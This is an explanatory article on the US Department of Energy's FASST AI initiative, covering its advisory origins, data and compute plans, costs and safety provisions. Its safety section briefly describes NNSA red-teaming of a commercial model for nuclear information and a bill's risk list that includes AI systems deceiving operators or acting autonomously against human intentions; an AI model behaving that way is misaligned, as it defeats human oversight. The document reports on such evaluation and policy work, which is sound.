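# The US Department of Energy's FASST initiative: its origins, design, cost and fate

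## The advisory reports that came before FASST, 2019 to 2024

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a plan to build AI systems for scientific research, energy and national security at the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). The department proposed it in 2024, under Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm. Congress never funded it as proposed.

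DOE's missions are energy, science and nuclear security. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Its Office of Science funds research and runs "user facilities", large instruments that outside scientists can apply to use. These include synchrotrons (ring-shaped particle accelerators whose X-rays show how atoms sit in a material), neutron sources, genomics centers and stations that measure the atmosphere. DOE also runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and its Exascale Computing Project prepared software, applications and hardware for machines that do a billion billion operations a second. A single experiment at an advanced facility can produce terabytes of data, and much of the early interest in AI at the laboratories came from the need to make sense of it.

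Two committees of outside experts advised DOE on the subject. The Secretary appoints the members of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB), who come from companies, universities and elsewhere. The Department of Energy (2023) describes the board's duties as "solely advisory", so the Secretary can ignore its recommendations. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) has the narrower job of advising the Office of Science on computing.

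### The first round of advice, 2019 and 2020

Between July and October 2019, the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories held four "AI for Science" town halls to collect ideas on what AI, large datasets and supercomputers could do for research over the next decade. More than 1,300 scientists attended from all 17 national laboratories, 39 companies and over 90 universities, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Subcommittee on AI/ML, Data-intensive Science and High-Performance Computing* (2020). The turnout shows real interest, though many attendees worked at institutions that stood to receive any resulting funding.

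In October 2019 Rick Perry, then Secretary of Energy, asked the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB) how DOE could best use AI. Samantha Ravich of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, and Thomas Rosenbaum, president of the California Institute of Technology, chaired the working group on the question. The group issued preliminary findings in March 2020 and its final report, *SEAB Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Working Group*, that August.

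It found three problems. DOE had no system for collecting and sharing AI data, models and results, so every project started from nothing, and researchers told the group that they had to become AI experts to do their own science. Cybersecurity for AI received so little attention that the group saw a threat to the "entire national security apparatus". Staff who wanted to specialize in AI had no clear career path, which would make them hard to hire and even harder to keep.

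The group based this on expert opinion, information from DOE's leadership and contact with four of the 17 laboratories. DOE's new Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office did maintain a database with summaries of more than 300 AI projects, but its first survey had left out the laboratories. The database was also a catalog of projects, not a shared store of data and models, so the first finding looks sound despite the group's limited contact with the laboratories.

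As a remedy the group proposed a "DOE-wide AI Capability", a central organization with steady leadership and long-term funding. It would:

- keep track of AI projects at every laboratory, including the weapons laboratories, advise researchers on tools, and set up a central repository of tagged data;
- review data for classified or sensitive material before anyone shared it;
- create an AI profession inside DOE, on the model of the Defense Department's corps of purchasing specialists;
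- set enforceable rules on which data to generate and keep, so that individual scientists no longer decided this alone;
- collect good cybersecurity practice and help the laboratories to adopt it.

The more ambitious March version centered on a new user facility with a "data lake" of cataloged, "AI-ready" datasets, a research cloud that joined commercial and government computers, and a branch office in each laboratory. The group had also urged DOE to start considering how AI would eventually be inspected and regulated. By August, the group had dropped regulation from its recommendations, and computing had no separate item. The group warned that China planned to spend $30 billion a year on AI, compared with about $2 billion of non-defense federal spending in the United States by 2022. It did not estimate the cost of its own proposal, and conceded that DOE would have to trade it off against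 other priorities.

ASCAC's subcommittee, which reported in September 2020, started with the needs of experiments. It heard from the organizers of the town halls and from researchers at Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and concluded that commercial AI would not be enough. Scientific datasets are often small and rarely have the labels that most training methods need. Collecting more data can require more time on an expensive instrument. The output has to be consistent with known physical laws, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Some uses, such as controlling a fusion reactor, would also need decisions in less than a millionth of a second.

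The subcommittee therefore asked the Office of Science for a ten-year AI for Science initiative with four themes: applications, algorithms and foundational research, software, and new hardware. The structure came from the exascale program, in which DOE had developed applications, software and hardware together so that each could shape the others. The subcommittee added algorithms as a fourth theme because the theory of deep learning (AI built on many-layered neural networks) was too weak. It argued that scientists would not trust these networks with important decisions until they better understood how the networks reach conclusions and when they fail.

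One example of the proposed research is the surrogate model, an AI model trained to imitate a slow physics simulation and give approximate answers far faster. To be useful, a surrogate must come with an estimate of its own error, and its users need to know how far outside its training data it still works. Because of questions like these, the schedule began with research, followed by development and deployment. Research would continue during the later phases because they were bound to raise new problems.

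The subcommittee wanted funding on the same scale as the exascale program. It also asked for a system to link instruments directly to AI computing, for graduate fellowships, and for partnerships with other agencies and countries. The subcommittee's charge covered only the Office of Science, so it offered no plan for nuclear weapons work or for DOE's energy offices.

### The laboratories' report of 2023

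The laboratories filled that gap themselves. After a series of workshops in the summer of 2022, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) set out a research agenda, with separate chapters for the Office of Science, the energy offices and NNSA. Its six lead authors came from six laboratories, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three that design nuclear weapons. One of the six was Rick Stevens of Argonne, who later sketched his own version of what FASST might involve.

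They sorted the methods into six clusters:

- surrogate models for scientific computing;
- foundation models, meaning large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, here for finding and combining scientific knowledge;
- "inverse design", in which a scientist specifies a property and the AI looks for a material or molecule that has it;
- the design, prediction and control of complex engineered systems;
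- AI and robotics for laboratories that run their own experiments;
- AI for programming and software engineering.

The important addition in the 2023 report is foundation models, which neither SEAB nor ASCAC had recommended in 2020. The report has a chapter on them and further chapters on what they would need, including data, AI-oriented hardware and staff.

### SEAB's memo of July 2024

SEAB returned to the subject after President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, when Granholm asked the board how DOE should organize itself to carry out the order. The board presented its answer, *Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Department of Energy*, on July 30, 2024.

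The board credited DOE with five strengths. DOE had the largest computing facility in the federal government, though the board acknowledged that private companies now had more computing power than the laboratories. It was the largest funder of research in the physical sciences, national security and the environment. Its 17 laboratories could serve as regional hubs. It had a mandate from Congress for security and competitiveness, which included NNSA's nuclear, biological and cyber work. Finally, it was awarding more than $100 billion in competitive grants for energy projects, and could use them to test AI in choosing sites and issuing permits.

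SEAB suggested that DOE build on these with an internal organization, "AI for US Competitiveness and Security". It would coordinate AI work across the department, deal with other agencies and industry, and work on energy-efficient computing and on clean, affordable power for AI. The board had in mind "perhaps a small team", with recruits from universities and companies who would challenge the laboratory scientists. From DOE's own history it drew five conditions for success:

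- a clear mission, with measures of success;
- staff on a par with the best outside the department;
- enough money to attract further investment from others;
- a leader who knew the field and could also build a team;
- the direct involvement and protection of the Secretary.

The need for the Secretary's protection was a weak point, since Granholm's term ended less than six months later.

The board's other proposal was public access. It accepted that, for much national security research, only people with security clearance should use the computers and data. For less sensitive science, such as climate prediction, it favored opening part of DOE's computing power and storage to researchers outside the laboratories, buying new machines suited to AI, and publishing datasets, algorithms and results. It also thought DOE should turn down or constrain projects that might worsen inequity or bias, cause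 social unrest or endanger national security. The board mostly described its ideas as "worth considering" and gave no budget, headcount or timetable.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board made a bolder hardware proposal in a second report that month, on electricity for data centers. According to its *Observations and Recommendations*, the board called for an AI testbed the size of a data center, where researchers from the laboratories, universities and industry could develop ways to train and run models on less energy. The board's account does not specify the testbed's size, but it puts the largest class of data centers at 300 to 1,000 megawatts.

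### Did FASST come from SEAB's advice?

SEAB's memo probably did not lead to FASST, although the board was advising Secretary Granholm on the same subject in the same month. DOE announced its FASST roadmap on July 16, 2024, as insideHPC's *DOE Announces AI for Science Roadmap* (2024) reported, and SEAB presented its memo two weeks later. The board did not mention FASST in the memo or in its summary of its own work at the end of Granholm's term, where it had good reason to claim some credit.

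An earlier draft of the memo could still have reached the people who planned FASST. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2023) recorded talks on clean-energy jobs and training in the minutes of its July 2023 meeting, but nothing on AI. By December the board had an Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which was due to give an update on January 16, 2024, according to the Department of Energy's meeting notice, *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (2023). The department then cancelled the meeting. Its list of the board's reports includes none on AI between August 2020 and July 2024.

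Part of the memo was probably drafted before late April. The board described a DOE report on AI and the power grid as a task the department had been given and didn't indicate that it was finished, but *DOE outlines how AI will shape the grid* (Behr, 2024) reported that DOE had released a report on that subject in late April. Board members may well have talked to DOE staff in those months, so influence is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

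There is better evidence that ideas moved in the opposite direction. In September 2023 DOE officials were already telling the Senate that their agency was best placed to balance the benefits and risks of AI, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach...* (2023). The following month the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB) devoted a public meeting to AI. The *SEAB Public Meeting Agenda* (2023) lists three laboratory leaders as the first speakers on the subject. Two of them, Stevens and Jason Pruet of Los Alamos, were lead authors of the laboratories' May 2023 report, so the board was due to hear the laboratories' case before it wrote its own report.

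The 2020 advice is a more plausible source because it came early enough. The table compares it with FASST's four pillars of AI-ready data, computing, models and applications.

| FASST pillar | Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 2020 | Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, 2020 | Closer to FASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ready data | Central repository, tagging, rules on what to keep | No theme of its own; data work runs through the other themes | SEAB |
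| Computing | Research cloud in the March findings; no separate item in August | New AI hardware, developed with industry, alongside exascale machines | ASCAC |
| Models | Mainly the sharing of models; some research ideas in March | Research on models that respect physical laws and estimate their own error | ASCAC |
| Applications | A short list of uses, across all of DOE's missions | Detailed priorities for materials, climate, biology, fusion and physics, in the Office of Science only | ASCAC on detail, SEAB on breadth |

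Overall, FASST looks more like ASCAC's advice than SEAB's. ASCAC wanted a large technical program that would build things. SEAB, in both 2020 and 2024, mainly wanted an office to coordinate what DOE already had. Two of its chief concerns in 2020, careers and cybersecurity, are not among FASST's pillars. SEAB's advice is closest to FASST on data, where its working group was already using the term "AI-ready" four years before FASST.

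These matches are weak evidence of influence, because almost any AI program could be divided into data, computing, models and applications. The more specific features of FASST suggest that it drew on the laboratories' 2023 report. DOE promised foundation models, which the laboratories had proposed but neither committee had recommended in 2020. It also described the purpose of FASST as AI for "science, energy, and national security", which is nearly the title of the laboratories' report, published a year earlier.

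## The plan of 2024: data, computing, models and applications

Deputy Secretary of Energy David Turk announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington. Turk asked the audience to imagine combining a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry" with the national laboratories' test facilities, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*.

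DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, then five months old, was responsible for the work. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had told DOE to set up an office to coordinate AI and other new technologies across its programs and laboratories. The office also covered biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum science.

Its director, Helena Fu, told Axios that FASST would address problems that companies "won't be investing in or can't invest in", such as national security missions and scientific discovery. She expected the models to work in "the language of biology or chemistry or physics", unlike those that suggest travel plans or help with essays. One early success was a battery material with 70% less lithium, which DOE had developed with Microsoft. This example does not fit Fu's argument well, since Microsoft was evidently willing to invest in materials science.

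The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the roadmap on July 16. In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Secretary Granholm presented FASST as an extension of the department's long-standing role in supercomputing. DOE aimed to work with universities and companies to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" for the national laboratories' 40,000 scientists and for other American researchers.

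### The four pillars

DOE divided the plan into four pillars, which the Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024) summarizes as follows:

- **AI-ready data.** DOE would convert its stores of scientific data, some of them classified, into the largest collection of high-quality, AI-ready datasets anywhere. Partners could use the data to train, test and validate models.
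- **Frontier-scale computing and platforms.** DOE would build energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, with the algorithms, fast networks and storage to go with them. It would develop the technology through agreements with vendors and other public-private partnerships.
- **Safe, secure and trustworthy models.** DOE would use the data and computers to train the most powerful AI models for science, and would study how such large systems behave.
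- **Applications.** Scientists would use the models in DOE's science, energy and security work, for example to find cancer drugs or batteries made of abundant materials.

Each pillar supplies the next, and the last supplies the first, in what DOE called a "virtuous cycle". In the battery example, a supercomputer trains a model on a dataset of measurements of known materials, and the model proposes new compounds. An "autonomous lab", which combines robotics, machine learning and simulation, then makes and tests those compounds. The results become training data for a better model, which proposes better compounds.

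The cycle works best where a robot can run many cheap experiments, as in much of materials science and chemistry. In fusion and climate research, by contrast, new data may require time on a scarce machine or years of observation.

In September the Department of Energy (2024) asked the public for comments, due by November 11. It asked which data to "tokenize" first, meaning to split into the small units that a model reads in training. It also asked whether to publish its data and models openly, how to keep the market for AI hardware competitive, how to work with industry, and which applications were ready for a breakthrough. These basic questions were still open two months after the roadmap, so DOE seems to have settled the program's structure but not much of its content. It still described FASST as a "proposed" initiative.

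### Rick Stevens's sketch

Rick Stevens of Argonne had already presented a much more detailed version to ASCAC on May 29, 2024, three weeks after the launch, calling it a "sketch of a plan." His numbers were not DOE policy, but AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) described him as one of the architects of FASST, so they are a good guide to the ambitions of the people behind it.

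Stevens's sketch of the plan in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* set a target of 1,000 trillion tokens of training data in five years. By his figures, Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4 had each trained on about 15 trillion, so the target was about 67 times as large. Accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and nuclear reactors would each supply 100 trillion tokens. Climate would supply 90 trillion, materials 60 trillion, biology and chemistry 35 trillion each, and computer science 3 trillion.

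This split probably reflects how much data each field produces rather than how useful the data would be. Biology, chemistry and materials, the fields that matter most for new drugs and batteries, would together provide only 13% of the tokens.

Stevens expected about 100 trillion tokens in the first few years and warned that any delay in preparing the data would delay the whole program. Preparing it would take a lot of labor and inference (running models that are already trained).

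Another, more basic difficulty was that language models read text, but much scientific data consists of measurements, images and simulation output. In *AuroraGPT*, a talk on Argonne's own science model, Thakur (2025) described an attempt to get around this by having language models rewrite raw records as "narratives". Putting the records into a fixed template was simpler, but the result was so repetitive that models memorized it. More than a year after Stevens set his target of 1,000 trillion tokens, Argonne was still looking for a way to tokenize scientific data directly, which makes the target look very optimistic.

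Stevens proposed 11 domain models to be trained on the data. Four were for energy and the environment: clean energy, the electric grid, carbon management and environmental science. Six more covered materials and chemistry, biology, particle physics, manufacturing, computing and nuclear security. The last was a "knowledge integration" model, which would read scientific papers and code, suggest hypotheses, talk to users and coordinate the other ten.

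AIP reported that the plan would take about 2,000 more staff, with around 100 people to develop and evaluate each model. The 11 models would account for about 1,100, leaving about 900 for data, computing and applications. A hundred people per model may have been too few, given that the Llama 3 team, which was listed on one of Stevens's own slides, had 327 members.

The table gives the yearly targets from Stevens's slides. The "hubs" would deploy and support the finished models. An AI exaflop (AI EF) is a billion billion operations a second at the low numerical precision that AI training uses.

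| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Domain models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The number of users is uncertain by a factor of ten. The schedule reaches 20,000 users in 2030, but in his talk Stevens said DOE would need to support "something like 200,000" researchers a day, according to AIP. He based that figure on the laboratories' staff and the outside scientists who use their facilities. He may have meant it as a goal for after 2030. Ten times as many users would need roughly ten times as much computing for inference, which would greatly increase the cost.

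### Why the sketch needed so much computing

Stevens's slides include a common rule of thumb for the cost of training a language model: six operations per token per parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So:

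training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Llama 3, takes 6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer that sustains 10 AI EF performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the training takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. Stevens had runs of this size in mind, as one of his slides has the note "10 EF for 100 days".

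The rule is fairly accurate. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, estimates that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, while the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. The developers considered about 90 days on 4,096 processors realistic for such a run. At the same speed, training the trillion-parameter model would take more than three years.

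Training takes longer with more data. If the trillion-parameter model trains on 100 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which take 694 days at 10 AI EF. Training ten such models in a year would require 200 AI EF running almost without a break. Stevens asked for 200 AI EF, ten times what he took DOE's existing exascale machines to provide, to train about ten frontier models a year. Since training runs rarely get close to a computer's rated speed, even that might have been too little for ten models of this size. He wanted another 200 AI EF for inference, spread over about ten sites.

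The alternative was to use DOE's existing supercomputers. But according to AIP, Stevens told ASCAC that building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, which other scientists needed.

These estimates assume that the model uses every parameter to process every token. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so training a model of a given size takes much less computing. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes such training on Aurora, Argonne's exascale computer. The largest model had 220 billion parameters, and the system kept about 90% of its efficiency when scaled from 384 to 12,288 processor units. Aurora could therefore handle fairly large models, but that is far short of training ten frontier models a year.

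### Did science need its own models?

FASST was based on the assumption that companies would not build these models themselves. Stevens said that AI companies had told the laboratories they were interested but "can't afford to do it", according to AIP. He argued that they lacked the resources to train their consumer models on the enormous amounts of data that DOE produces.

Glenn Lockwood disagreed in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, his public answer to DOE's request for comment in November 2024. He had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, so he knew both, but he also worked in the industry that he wanted DOE to rely on.

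Lockwood's first complaint was that DOE used "foundation model" for two very different things. Its experts would talk about models with trillions of parameters, then cite as evidence scientific models with a few billion, which take a couple of hours to train. He thought DOE had to choose, because the two kinds of model had little in common:

- If DOE wanted trillion-parameter language models, it should leave them to industry. Specialized training can improve a language model, but Lockwood argued that a larger general one will still beat it. He estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would have occupied the whole of DOE's Frontier supercomputer for three to six months. A trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long.
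- If DOE wanted small scientific models, its data gave it a real advantage. It could also use "distillation", in which a large commercial model generates high-quality training data for a small one. DOE's own computers would be enough for that.

The complaint about terms is fair. Stevens's slides include GPT-4, which he put at about 1.8 trillion parameters, alongside two models thousands of times smaller: MatterGen, which designs materials, and MACE-MP-0, which simulates atoms. Stevens did note that models other than language models scale differently, but he set yearly targets for the number of "domain-specific foundation models" without saying how large they should be.

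The argument that larger general models win is strong for language models but doesn't apply to much else. A better chatbot can't replace a fast, accurate model of the forces between atoms. DOE also has classified data that it can't simply give to a company. Of Stevens's 11 models, the knowledge integration model was the most vulnerable to competition from general language models, because they already read papers and write code well.

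### What the laboratories used in 2025 and 2026

Some people at the laboratories soon moved toward Lockwood's position. Hoisie (2025) outlined a "FASST 2.0 concept" in *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, a January 2025 talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its AI strategy began with giving DOE's scientists "first class access" to leading models. DOE would then write challenge problems and test commercial AI on them, partly to decide how much to invest in each of the four pillars. Under Stevens's sketch, DOE would have started building without such a test.

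On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine of the laboratories spent the day testing reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems, as Thakur reported. They worked on more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 responses. One Brookhaven researcher credited an OpenAI model with deriving a new equation in statistical physics, despite "quite a few errors" along the way. The participants were volunteers and OpenAI staff were in the room, so the event is better evidence of interest in the models than of lasting use.

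Argonne also runs a service that lets researchers use AI models on the laboratory's own computers. In September 2025 it offered about 30 models, most of them, according to Thakur's list, from companies including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and China's Alibaba. By then the service had handled over 8.7 million requests. Thakur did not break these down by model, so the list doesn't show which models scientists preferred.

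The service has since spread to users at several other laboratories, including teams on the Genesis Mission, the federal AI program that followed FASST. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026) cites ChemGraph, which uses language models to manage multi-step molecular simulations. ChemGraph suggests a compromise between Stevens and Lockwood, in which a general model plans the work and specialized software does the physics.

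AuroraGPT, a project Stevens led at Argonne to build a science model, was the most direct test of his idea. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes it as a pilot for the kind of general-purpose scientific model envisioned under FASST, with planned sizes from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. In January 2025 Stevens was still calling language models for science "a big target" for the Aurora supercomputer, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025).

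The results were much smaller. Argonne paid for AuroraGPT out of its internal research budget, and the only AuroraGPT model with a stated size on Thakur's list had 7 billion parameters, while a Llama model on the same list had 405 billion. The project produced useful tools: a system that picks the software needing the least computing to extract text adequately from each scientific PDF, a faster way to remove duplicate documents, and a method for evaluating AI models as research assistants. By December 2025, Foreman (2025) was presenting the project in *AuroraGPT* as a "toolbox" of data pipelines, software and evaluations. Argonne still offers the models, but they never became the large scientific assistant that Stevens had in mind.

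This doesn't prove the idea wrong, because AuroraGPT never had the money or staff that Stevens wanted for a single FASST model, but it supports Lockwood's view that DOE would struggle to keep up with companies on general language models.

DOE is still developing models for science. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce foundation models "designed specifically to accelerate scientific discovery", with weights (the trained parameters) that anyone can download. It released the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee AI. FedScoop (2026) reported that DOE is also asking outside organizations to contribute base models, scientific datasets and expertise in fine-tuning. Stevens was too pessimistic in expecting companies to leave scientific models to the government, since some are now helping to build them.

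## The safety and security work in the plan

FASST's third pillar was to build AI models that were safe and trustworthy as well as powerful. Supporters argued that building such models would help the government manage the risks of AI.

One concern was that large models behave unexpectedly, often showing "emergent" abilities that their developers did not train them to have. DOE would learn to predict and manage this behavior by training large models itself. According to Axios, DOE planned to build foundation models partly to find out how they work and how to tell whether a model is trustworthy.

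The other reason was independence from the industry. Stevens argued in his May 2024 slides that the government could not regulate AI without deep expertise of its own, and that DOE could supply it as a "trusted neutral party".

But safety was not his main concern. He objected in an early slide that the government had focused on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing in the technology, and he put his slides about risk in a backup section at the end.

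### What a trustworthy model must do

In that backup section, Stevens listed seven goals for a trustworthy model. It should:

- act in line with human values and the limits of its task;
- obey the known laws of physics and logic when the work requires it;
- behave reproducibly and give reproducible results;
- cope with noisy data and changing conditions;
- respect privacy and resist manipulation by people who want restricted information;
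- comply with regulations and policies;
- explain its reasoning and justify its conclusions.

Some of these are fairly easy to check. A scientist can run a model twice and compare the results, or test whether a simulated fluid conserves mass. It is much harder to know whether a model's explanation is the real reason for its answer, because a model can produce a plausible justification for almost any answer.

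Stevens left four questions about measurement open: how to compare the behavior of different models systematically, test everything a model knows about a field, assess new or emergent scientific abilities, and assess a model's skill at combining scientific knowledge. Three of the four are about what a model knows or can do, and none is directly about how to tell whether a model shares human values or can resist manipulation. The list therefore works better as a specification for a good scientific tool than as a plan for safety research.

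### What the 2023 executive order assigned to DOE

DOE had safety work to do before it proposed FASST. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan a set of AI testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing) and tools for evaluating models (Federal Register, 2023). The tools had to show whether a model could produce nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats, and they had to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day. The order also required DOE to develop "guardrails" to reduce the risks.

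The order provided no new money for this and gave DOE no power over companies. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report it to the Department of Commerce, along with the results of their own safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

Stevens's slides overstated DOE's role by calling it the lead agency for reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The order required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate those risks and to consult DOE.

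### The risk program in the DOE AI Act

The DOE AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, would have gone further than the order by making research on AI risks and "alignment" a legal duty of FASST. The original text, in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), defined alignment as a field of safety research that tries to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". The definition does not specify whose intentions count, and a model that faithfully helped a terrorist would satisfy it, so the bill also had to deal with misuse.

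It did so through an "AI risk program" to evaluate and reduce the dangers of AI systems. The Secretary of Energy would run it in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the heads of the intelligence community and the National Security Agency (NSA). The program had to draw up a taxonomy, or classified list, of risks that covered at least seven abilities of AI:

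- to generate information at a given level of secrecy;
- to help produce nuclear weapons information;
- to help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security;
- to help create malware and other serious cyber threats;
- to undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
- to deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise work against their goals;
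- to act autonomously, with little or no human involvement, in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The last two were an important addition, because the executive order had asked DOE to test only for dangerous outputs. In November 2024, a Senate committee reported a version that extended the list to nine items. This version, printed in U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), added the risk that hackers could compromise a system's data, and any emerging or unforeseen risk that the Secretary identified.

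Neither version set a threshold at which DOE had to withhold a model, required the Secretary to set one later, or gave anyone the power to block a release. The closest provision required DOE to develop ways for agencies and companies to release open-science models responsibly, safely and to the country's benefit, but did not define a responsible release. DOE would also have reported the program's findings to Congress each year.

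Leaving a threshold out of the law was defensible because tests for these abilities were immature, as Stevens's open questions show, and any figure Congress chose in 2024 would soon have been out of date. But Congress could have told the Secretary to set a threshold and keep it current.

The bill's definition of a foundation model made the omission more serious. Such a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters, and it had to be good at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. The bill gave DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. Read literally, it would have ordered DOE to build dangerous models without any rule about when to withhold them, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

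### Would building models have made AI easier to govern?

If DOE trains frontier models to learn how to govern them, it also adds to the capabilities that need governing. This hardly matters for general language models, since companies were building them anyway, but it matters more for specialized scientific models. Stevens's proposed biology model would have covered synthetic biology, protein design and microbial engineering, and some of the same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen. The executive order set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models, which suggests that the White House had a similar worry.

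FASST's larger models would also have been in the range the order treated as potentially dangerous. For example, training a trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens would have taken six times as many operations as the general reporting threshold.

Stevens's slides suggest a possible reply. More than 600,000 language models were already in circulation, and developers were finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller models and cheaper training. If powerful models were going to spread whether or not DOE built its own, DOE would need to understand them.

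But DOE could learn a lot without training frontier models. To test whether a commercial model reveals nuclear secrets, it mainly needs weapons experts, classified information and a secure computer. If DOE trained a model itself, researchers could also examine versions saved during training to see when an ability first appears, and remove some of the training data to find out what caused it. They can do much of this with smaller models, although some abilities may appear only in large ones. The safety argument therefore supports a series of experiments with models of increasing size, but not training ten frontier models a year, which would need its own scientific case.

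The argument from independence is strongest for nuclear weapons, where NNSA has knowledge that no company can legally collect for itself. Elsewhere, DOE would have been less neutral than Stevens claimed. FASST would have made it a developer of frontier models, and the Senate bill would have directed it to seek partnerships with companies in all four parts of the program. DOE would have had an interest in favorable test results for its own and its partners' models.

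A related problem has since arisen at the NSA, which now both sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability in AI models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized this arrangement because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It recommended assessments by federally funded research centers that do not depend on developers for money. FASST would have needed a similar separation between the people who built models and those who tested them, but the bill did not require one.

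### The danger of training on classified data

Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies called FASST arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative. But he warned Axios that if DOE alone housed the classified models, adversaries would have "a single point of attack".

Governments normally protect secrets by dividing them up, so that even people with a security clearance see only what they need for their work. A model trained on the records of many secret programs puts that information in one place. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so a spy who stole the weights could try to extract secrets by questioning the model for as long as they liked. An employee with legitimate access to the model might also extract secrets from programs they had no permission to see.

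Kaushik called for advanced cybersecurity and "security by design", or building in protection from the start. DOE could, for example, train a separate model for each group of secrets, but each model would then learn from less data. Spreading the models across several agencies would remove the single point of attack but give spies more places to break into. His warning is therefore a good argument for limiting what each model learns and who can use it, but a weaker one against housing the models at DOE.

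The Senate committee partly addressed the problem by adding compromised data to the list of risks and requiring data security measures throughout the program. DOE still had practical questions to settle in December 2025, when, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), NNSA was asking companies, universities and think tanks for information on classified environments for developing and using AI.

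### NNSA's tests of commercial models

NNSA had begun testing commercial models before DOE announced FASST. From April 2024, its experts "red-teamed" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it misbehave to find out whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

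In October 2024, a Biden administration national security memorandum made NNSA the government's lead tester of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. Lawfare reports that the memorandum assigned cyber threats to the NSA and chemical and biological threats to Homeland Security. NNSA had 120 days to develop rapid, systematic tests. The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* specified that some of these would use classified information, and that NNSA would combine automated tests with human red-teaming.

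DOE also worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the government's AI Safety Institute. In October 2024, DOE announced that the two departments had agreed earlier that year to cooperate on safety research and testing (DOE, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). In November the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose first members included DOE and ten of its laboratories (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

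### After January 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, including its instructions to DOE, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The national security memorandum remained in force for another 16 months, and NNSA's testing continued.

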